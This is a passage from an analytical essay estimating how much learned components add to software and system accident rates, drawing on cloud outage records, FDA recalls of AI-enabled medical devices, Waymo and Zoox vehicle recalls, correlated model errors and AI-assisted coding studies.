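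Outage records miss failures in which a model's predictions get worse while the software keeps running. An executive told Huyen about one such case, at a company that used a model to predict how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well at first, but a year later the company was ordering too much of some items, which expired, and too little of others, which lost it sales. Staff corrected the model's predictions by hand until these became too poor to use. In other businesses, it takes longer to find out whether a prediction was right. A bank may learn that its model missed a fraudulent payment only when the customer disputes it, and customers often have one to three months to do so.

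The proportion of failures that are silent is hard to estimate. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 69%. The paper also reports 52% after adding 14 invented cases, but these can't confirm a finding about real incidents. More importantly, the sample leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, and it favours those that did serious harm.

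A small change in what operators notice could greatly alter the Microsoft results. If operators recorded every crash and slowdown but only one in five incidents with invalid output, the recorded 14.5% would represent five times as many incidents, and invalid output would make up about 46% of the true total. Even this corrected share would not show how many of those incidents the models caused, because worn-out GPUs and deployment mistakes would have caused some of them.

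The failures missing from outage records may include some that are clearly interactions. Huyen describes a service that recommends songs and learns from what people click on. If two songs are almost equally popular but the service lists one slightly higher, more people click on that one. The service treats those clicks as evidence of preference and ranks the song higher still. Every part works as intended, but the other song's musicians lose listeners, and no monitor would report an outage. A chart that ranks songs by clicks using hand-written rules has the same feedback loop, so even a complete record of such losses would need to be compared with losses from a conventional chart to show how much the learned component adds.

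## Recall records of medical devices and automated vehicles

Regulators list recalls of products with and without learned components in the same databases, so recall records allow a comparison between the two that most outage records do not. In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a product that breaks the rules its regulator enforces. The correction may be only a software update, and a recall does not require an injury, so recall records include hazards as well as accidents.

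### Recalls in the first year

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which lets a manufacturer sell a device that is similar enough to an existing one without requiring a trial on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, where a recall that covered two devices counts as two.

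Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues call this about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, so the comparison doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. Only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year, rising to 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

Shorter follow-up can double the share of recalls that come early, even if the risk is the same. Suppose that every 100 devices, with or without AI, have 4 recalls in their first year and 2 in each later year. Over nine years, 100 ordinary devices will have 20 recalls, 20% of them in the first year. If the AI devices are newer and researchers can follow them for only four years, they will count 10 recalls per 100 devices, 40% of them in the first year. Lee and colleagues had limited follow-up for devices cleared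 after 2022, so this effect may explain part of the doubling.

### Twenty-seven years of recall causes

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares the causes of recalls in three groups of 510(k) devices. The AI group contains devices from a list that the FDA compiles by hand. The ordinary group contains all other 510(k) devices. The software group comes from searching recall records for the word "software" in the device's name, its description, or the stated reason or cause of the recall.

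| | Ordinary devices | Software group | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 167,864 | 3,071 | 878 |
| Recalls | 43,100 | 9,639 | 162 |
| Recalls with a software cause | 3,715 (9%) | 3,715 (39%) | 75 (46%) |
| Recalls caused by a change, such as a software update or a new supplier | 2,122 (5%) | 495 (5%) | 11 (7%) |
| Recalls still under investigation | 4,011 (9%) | 608 (6%) | 37 (23%) |

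The baseline for ordinary devices is therefore 9%. The software group's 39%, which looks like a fairer comparison, depends on how the search worked. The search covered the stated cause, so it found every recall with a software cause. It would have found a heart monitor recalled for a cracked case only if the word "software" appeared somewhere in the record. If it missed many such recalls, the true share for software-driven devices is below 39%. The totals of 3,715 would have matched even if the search had missed such recalls, though Chen, Teng and colleagues take the match as a sign that it missed nothing.

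One can calculate a crude rate ratio from their totals, although they do not give one. AI devices had 18 recalls per 100 devices and ordinary devices had 26, a ratio of 0.7. For recalls with a software cause, the figures are 8.5 and 2.2 per 100 devices, a ratio of 3.9. AI devices therefore look somewhat safer than ordinary ones if one counts all recalls, but about four times as bad if one counts only those with a software cause.

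The ratio of 3.9 is misleading because many ordinary devices, such as bone screws, contain no software that could fail. If a quarter of the ordinary devices contained software, those devices would have had about 8.9 software-caused recalls per 100, and the ratio would be close to 1. The ratio would be 1.9 if half contained software and 0.4 if a tenth did. The study does not report what proportion did. The ratios also do not account for time on the market. AI devices are newer on average and have had less time to accumulate recalls, so a comparison per year of use would probably give higher ratios.

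Engineers' changes caused a slightly larger share of AI recalls, 7% against 5%, but the 7% is only 11 recalls, too few to show a difference. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 3% to 12%, which includes 5%. A larger share might be expected, because retraining a learned component can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

The categories also don't show whether a learned component was at fault. "Software design" accounts for 68 of the 75 software-caused AI recalls, and it could cover a badly trained model, a mistake in hand-written code or a mismatch between two programs. It would probably also have covered the race condition in the Therac-25. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software issues, a much larger share than 46%, although both studies draw on FDA-cleared AI devices. Its examples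 include scans that the software lost or sent to multiple patients, and delays in starting hardware, all of which conventional software can cause.

### Hardware, testing and manufacturers

Many recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with software. The same study lists recalls for a low battery, a faulty tilt mechanism and a lock that prevented scanning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI devices that were only software with those that combined software and hardware. Of the 664 software-only devices, 14 (2.1%) were recalled, compared with 29 of the 239 combined devices (12.1%). After adjustment for other differences, the combined devices still had about 4.5 times the risk of recall (95% interval 1.9 to 10.7).

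Software-only devices had fewer recalls than devices that combine software and hardware, which suggests that hardware, or its connection to the software, contributes more to recalls than learned components do. If learned components caused most of the recalls, the numbers should have been close. However, a company that sells only software can often fix a fault with an update that it does not label as a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates, so software-only devices may look safer than they are.

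Poor testing before sale is another possible explanation for recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of trials was among the most important drivers of recalls. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

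The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and for the problems that users and manufacturers had reported. For a typical combined device with no reported problems, they estimated that the chance of a recall in the first year was 4.9% if the device had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The intervals around these estimates overlap widely. Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for hardware, which may explain part of their larger estimate. But adjusting for reported problems could hide a real effect, because poor testing may have led to those problems.

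Limited testing can explain why some AI devices have more recalls than others, but it doesn't necessarily explain a difference between AI devices and conventional ones, because conventional 510(k) devices don't need a trial on patients either. To attribute such a difference to limited testing, we would need to know that manufacturers test AI devices less than comparable conventional ones.

The type of manufacturer had an even stronger association with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices in Lee's study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products early. Alternatively, these companies may be larger and sell more devices and more hardware, so more people could find a fault. Their 98.7% share of recalled units fits this explanation but does not prove it.

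Nobody has sorted the medical recalls by whether they arose from an interaction. If interaction accounted for 8% to 27% of the software-caused recalls, as it did for serious incidents in the cloud records, that would be 6 to 20 of the 75 in the 27-year study. Some recalls might also arise from how people and devices work together. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems, such as staff using a device in a way its manufacturer had not expected, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, though these problems did not necessarily cause the recalls.

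### How driving software combines trained and written parts

Recalls of driverless cars give more detail about what went wrong. Driving software usually works in stages. A perception stage turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead. A prediction stage estimates where each object will go, and a planning stage chooses the car's path. Engineers train the perception stage because nobody can write rules that recognise every cyclist. They have traditionally hand-written much of the planning stage, with rules such as stopping at a red light, although some companies now train parts of it too.

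In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filing. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and its competitor Zoox filed at least ten recalls in 2025 and 2026. The filings don't identify which software components the companies trained, so sorting the faults into those of learned and conventional components is partly guesswork.

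Two of Zoox's recalls point to perception failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a car drove into the scene of a fire because its software did not detect heavy smoke. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes a scooter rider who hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a stationary or very slow car could lose track of a person lying next to it.

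NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. Because the car had detected the water, the fault was probably in how the software planned its response.

### School buses and other meetings of parts

The clearest fault between parts involved school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened:

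1. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses.
2. In August 2025, Waymo released a new version with a different method of predicting what other road users would do.
3. When a car stopped for a school bus, the new predictions sometimes led the software to conclude that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The software then moved the car forward to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

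The features for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before the prediction method changed. As with the thermometer repair that disrupted a heating controller, a change to one part altered the effect of another. The prediction method was probably a trained component, but a change to hand-written predictions could have had the same result.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this fault, and it finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. But NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents in its investigation happened after that date, and it has opened an inquiry into whether the remedy works. The later incidents may have another cause, so the interaction might explain only a minority of all the incidents in the investigation.

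Another fault is harder to assign to one part. In April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway in Las Vegas towards a Zoox robotaxi and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the resulting collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. The fault could lie in the prediction, which was wrong, or in the planning software, which chose a path that left no time to react to a wrong prediction. As with the odd caption for the diaper cake, which part was at fault depends on a specification that may not exist.

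Other recalls combine several faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that drove into construction zones on freeways. Some did not recognise the zone, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding a different hazard. Zoox gives three causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) for cars that crossed lane lines near intersections: wrong labels for double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking traffic. The first is probably a perception fault, but the other two could come from hand-written code.

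There is too little information to locate the fault in the last three recalls. In the first, Waymo's cars had hit gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* gives no cause, and a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* does not specify whether the cars detected these barriers badly or responded badly to them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the other two recalls, both in November 2026. One followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. The other concerned closed freeway lanes.

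Waymo had updated its software in June to handle construction zones on freeways. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

| Recall | Vehicles | Known events | Probable place of the fault |
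|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | 1 | Trained part |
| Zoox, person beside the car | 270 | 1 | Trained part |
| Waymo, flooded road | 3,791 | 1 | Written part |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Between parts |
| Zoox, car in a driveway | 270 | 1 | Trained part or between parts |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Several places |
| Zoox, lane crossings | 332 | 62 | Several places |
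| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | Not known | Not known |
| Waymo, police directions | 4,488 | 1 | Not known |
| Waymo, closed lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Not known |

Only the school-bus recall is clearly a case of interaction. The driveway collision, the two recalls with several faults and the three with no known cause might also be, so the total is between one and seven out of ten. If an interaction accident requires a collision or an injury, none of the ten clearly qualifies, because the school-bus fault led only to citations.

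### What the vehicle recalls can be compared with

These recalls also reflect how closely the companies and regulators watch the cars. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets and can review what each car did, and Zoox reported its collisions to NHTSA under a standing order. One car's encounter with flood water led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. A software fault in privately owned cars might occur many times before anyone connected the cases, so comparing recall counts would exaggerate the relative danger of robotaxis.

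Events per mile would be a better measure, and the school-bus case allows a rough estimate. NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013 puts Waymo's driving in 2025 at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, which gives a rate of about 0.8 per million miles. This rate understates how often the fault occurred, since the first known event did not lead to a citation.

However, this figure has no baseline, because no company runs a robotaxi service on conventional software alone. The usual alternative to learned perception is a human driver. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers and, according to Rivers, reports 95% fewer serious crashes. That comparison matters for road safety, but it cannot measure how much learned components add to accidents in conventional software.

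## Estimating the increase

Nobody has measured how much a learned component adds to the rate of interaction accidents. The outage and recall records do not include matched sets of systems with and without learned components. But one can estimate the rate ratio from the share of failures attributed to the learned component, using some assumptions about the rest.

### From a share of failures to a rate ratio

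Suppose a service has 100 failures in a year. Its learned part causes 30 of them, and the other 70 would have happened even if conventional software had done that part's job. The rate ratio is therefore 100/70, or about 1.43. In general, if the learned part causes a share *s* of the failures, the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*).

The 30% matches the share of Google's pipeline outages that McGlohon describes as inherent to machine learning. Other shares from the outage records give different ratios:

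| What one attributes to the learned part | Share | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output in severe Microsoft incidents, April to June 2025 | 3% | 1.03 |
| Invalid output in severe Microsoft incidents, 2020 to 2024 | 14.5% | 1.17 |
| Google outages "inherent to ML" | 30% | 1.43 |
| Google outages directly related to machine learning | 37.5% | 1.60 |
| Invalid output at Microsoft, 2020 to 2024, if operators recorded only one in five such incidents | 46% | 1.85 |

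These illustrative ratios cover failures of every kind, and the ratio for interaction accidents alone could be quite different. Suppose 20 of the 100 failures are interaction accidents. If 3 of those 20 came from the learned part, the ratio for interaction accidents would be 20/17, or 1.18. If 10 did, it would be 2. The published figures from Google and Microsoft don't include this breakdown.

Failures are also hard to assign to one part. *Unsafe at any AUC*, following Leveson, attributes accidents to a combination of factors. Microsoft's speech-model crashes, for example, involved both the model and the program that read its output. For this calculation, *s* should include every failure that would not have happened without the learned part, even if engineers blamed a conventional program. The Microsoft shares in the table also include invalid output from a worn-out processor, which *s* should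 exclude.

Learned components may also make failures last longer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI incidents at Microsoft took 1.72 times as long to mitigate as other incidents (1.12/0.65). Multiplying this by the rate ratio of 1.17 gives about 2, so a service with a learned part would spend about twice as much time in incidents as one without.

The difference in mitigation time held for every type of fix and every level of severity, so it isn't due only to a different mix of incidents. But the averages include low-severity incidents, which engineers often leave open for a long time because they do little harm. Many of the AI services were also new, and if experience removed half of the extra time, the factor of 1.72 would fall to 1.36, and the total incident time would be about 1.6 times that of a conventional service.

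### Why the true ratio could be lower or higher

The ratio of 1.43 holds only if conventional software would have done the learned part's job without failing. But hand-written rules fail too. If they had caused 10 failures in the example, the service would have had 80 failures without learning, and the ratio would be 1.25. At 30 failures the ratio would be 1, and above 30 the learned part would have made the service safer. This last outcome is plausible for jobs that suit rules badly, such as reading smudged labels.

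On the other hand, some of the 70 remaining failures may come from conventional software that exists only to serve the model. If 20 of them did, and the rules would have caused no failures, the service would have had 50 failures without learning, and the ratio would be 2. If the rules would instead have caused 10 failures, the service would have had 60, and the ratio would be 1.67.

Wrong answers that nobody reports would raise the ratio further. But people can also wrongly blame a model. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021), a talk on machine-learning outages, describes a hypothetical online yarn shop whose customers complain about odd search results while its revenue falls. An engineer finds nothing wrong with the model. Warm weather has made customers want lighter yarns, and the shop's best supplier has run out of them.

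Medical device reports have similar gaps. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. Many of the reports concerned wrong results, so such errors can be recorded.

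However, the FDA's form classifies each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Babic and colleagues argue that these categories do not suit a device that becomes less accurate because its patients differ from those in its training data. The reports on AI devices were also less complete. For example, 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Even complete reports would not be enough to calculate a rate, because the database does not record how often each device was used.

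### When many systems share the same mistakes

Failures can also coincide when many companies rely on the same model, or on different models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

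This matters if an engineer uses one model to check another and reviews only the questions on which they disagree. When both models are wrong, the check will miss the error 60% of the time instead of 33%, or 1.8 times as often. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup was useless because it was identical to the primary system.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree. Suppose a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which each model picks in 75% of its errors, and two other wrong answers, which it picks in 12.5% each. When two independent models were both wrong, they would then give the same answer 59% of the time. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect the questions. Whatever the reason for the agreement, the error still gets through the engineer's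 check.

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily raise the average accident rate. If each of 100 shops loses its pricing model on one day in 100, an average of one shop fails per day, whether the shops fail on different days or all on the same day. The rate ratio is the same in both cases, but customers have nowhere else to go if every shop fails at once.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, although every employer still rejected three-quarters of the applicants. Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

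Conventional services can also fail together, as they did in Amazon's October 2025 outage, so the estimated increase should include only the sharing that learned components add.

### Jobs that software did not do before

Companies also use learned components for jobs that no conventional program could do well enough to be useful, such as writing captions for arbitrary photographs. These jobs have no conventional accident rate to divide by, so the ratio is undefined. The relevant measure is instead the total number of accidents, which is the accident rate multiplied by the exposure.

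Even when the ratio of the new accident rate to the old one is known, a change in exposure can matter more. Suppose a parcel company runs conventional sorting machines for 1,000 machine-years and has one interaction accident. Learned components then raise the accident rate by 20%, but they also let the company sort parcels that its old machines could not handle, so it runs ten times as many machines. Over the same period, it should now expect 12 accidents (1.2 × 10). Nine of the 11 extra accidents come from running more machines at the old rate, and two come from the higher rate. Even if learned components halved the rate, the company would expect five times as many accidents.

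How many of those nine accidents to attribute to learning depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If people had sorted the extra parcels by hand, they would have had accidents too, and a fair comparison would subtract those from the nine. If nobody had sorted the extra parcels, all nine accidents would be new.

The calculation also assumes that a machine's risk doesn't depend on how many others are running. That may be wrong for systems that react to each other, as the booksellers' pricing programs did. Going from ten such programs to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110. The programs in most pairs will never affect each other, so accidents would probably not increase 110-fold, but they could increase more than tenfold.

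### Faster changes to conventional code

AI can also lead to accidents in software that has no learned component, because programmers now use it to write and edit code. The finished program still consists of explicit rules, although people did not write all of them. More code means more changes, and changes started several of the recorded accidents, including Cloudflare's outage and Waymo's trouble with school buses.

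In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Output is usually counted in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that developers later reversed did not rise.

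Even if the share of changes that are reversed stays constant, making more changes leads to more reversals. A company that reverses 2% of its changes will reverse 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000. He and colleagues compared output before and after developers adopted AI, and estimated that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Reversals are only a rough sign of accidents, and He and colleagues warn that counting them misses many defects and incidents. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. But developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were.

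Code review may be a greater concern. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer who knows another part of the system might notice that a change will break it, so less human review could lead to more interaction accidents. The study did not test this.

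The effect on accidents depends on what share of them begin with a change. If half do, doubling the number of changes would raise the accident rate by 50%, assuming each change is as risky as before. If 16% do, which was the share of incidents at Carbon Health that involved a breaking change, the rate would rise by 16%. These increases are about as large as those in the earlier table, although the software contains no learned component.

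Surveys also suggest that faster coding makes software less stable. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. Teams with loosely coupled systems gained from AI, while those with tightly coupled systems gained little or nothing, which fits Perrow's theory. But these are associations in survey answers, and teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways.

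TechTarget quotes Harvey as saying that the instability was no surprise, because companies feel pressure to move faster and deal with stability later. Some may already be turning to stability. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its testing and its ability to undo changes.

More code may not mean much more software in use, either. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of over 700 firms in which AI greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms shipped. Code that never reaches users cannot harm them, but if firms put more changes into each release, the risk per release could still rise.

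The indirect route also complicates any comparison between the two kinds of system because it raises the baseline. Suppose conventional systems have 1 accident per 1,000 machine-years and systems with learned components have 1.43. If faster coding adds 0.5 to both rates, they become 1.5 and 1.93, and the ratio falls from 1.43 to 1.29. The learned component would seem to matter less, even though both kinds of system would be more dangerous than before.

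### Who expects a modest increase, and who a large one

Google's reliability engineers tend to treat learned components as another source of familiar problems. McGlohon concludes that "ML systems are weird, but no more than other systems we deal with", and Papasian and Underwood's outage study supports the same view. In a talk, Underwood more cautiously describes machine-learning outages as often typical of other distributed systems, "but not always". None of these engineers gives a rate ratio, but their view implies a modest one.

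Kästner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about combining learned components. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also stresses AI's continuity with earlier technologies. But it is about how society adopts and controls AI, so it offers only general support for the view that the increase in accidents is modest.

Writers who apply Perrow's theory to AI usually expect more accidents. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, considers it plausible that many uses of AI are "even more susceptible to normal accidents" than nuclear power or aviation. He argues that learned systems are opaque, so their operators can't foresee how they will behave or reconstruct what went wrong. Operators may not recognise a near miss, and so lose a warning. AI systems also act too fast for people to step in, and safeguards add more parts that can fail. Competition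 encourages companies and armies to put speed before safety.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly argues that a larger role for AI makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich expects AI to magnify design errors and human failures. None of the three gives a figure for the increase.

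Much of Maas's case also applies to conventional software. The estimate he cites, 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, covers the software industry as a whole. Conventional programs can also act too fast for people to step in, as in the Therac-25, and their safeguards can cause failures, as at Amazon. Maas also compares AI with nuclear plants and aircraft, whereas the rate ratio compares it with conventional software doing the same job. He could therefore be right that AI is more accident-prone than a nuclear plant even if the ratio is close to 1.

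Opacity is the part of Perrow's argument that applies most clearly to learned components, since a neural network has no written rules for an engineer to read. But opacity leads to accidents only if the network's unexpected behavior affects something important before anyone corrects it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which also draws on Perrow, notes that applying his theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the relevant interactions.

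The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they have different systems in mind. In McGlohon's account of Google's pipeline, a developer may notice on a dashboard that a model's quality is slipping and correct the problem before it affects many users. This system is loosely coupled, and Maas himself expects fewer accidents where people have time to catch errors, or where everyone involved shares an interest in safety. He worries mainly about financial trading, cyberattacks and warfare, which the outage records do not cover. The ratio could therefore be modest for web services and large for automated trading.

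Maas recommends using varied AI designs so that they don't all fail together. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying models from different companies would provide less protection than he hoped.

### How many accidents a study would need

To settle the question, researchers would need two groups of systems that do the same job and have the same exposure, one with learned components and one without. They usually aim for 95% confidence, which allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If accidents happen independently, the number needed in the conventional group to detect a ratio *R* is about

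(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen confidence and power, and ln is the natural logarithm. The other group would have *R* times as many accidents.

| Ratio to detect | Accidents, conventional group | Accidents, group with learned components |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 590 | 690 |
| 1.4 | 119 | 166 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 |

At the rate in the parcel company example, collecting 119 accidents would take 119,000 machine-years. Carbon Health, with 3.6 breaking-change incidents a year, would need 33 years to collect that many. Azure, with about 47 data-format mismatches a year among its severe incidents, would need two and a half years.

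Large companies may already have enough incidents. Chen and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents in Microsoft's database, most of them minor. If interaction accounts for 8% to 27% of conventional incidents, as in the surveys, researchers would have to classify about 440 to 1,500 of them to find 119 interaction accidents. They would also need to know how much each service was used, which Microsoft has not published.

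The study would need more accidents if some of them happened together. For example, if each fault caused an accident in three services at once, the number required would triple, because each group of three would provide only as much information as one independent accident.

A larger study would not correct for differences in reporting. Suppose the true ratio is 1.4, but operators notice 90% of the accidents in conventional systems and only 60% of those in systems with learned components. The recorded ratio would then be 1.4 × 0.6/0.9, or about 0.93, and learned components would appear slightly safer than the software they replaced.
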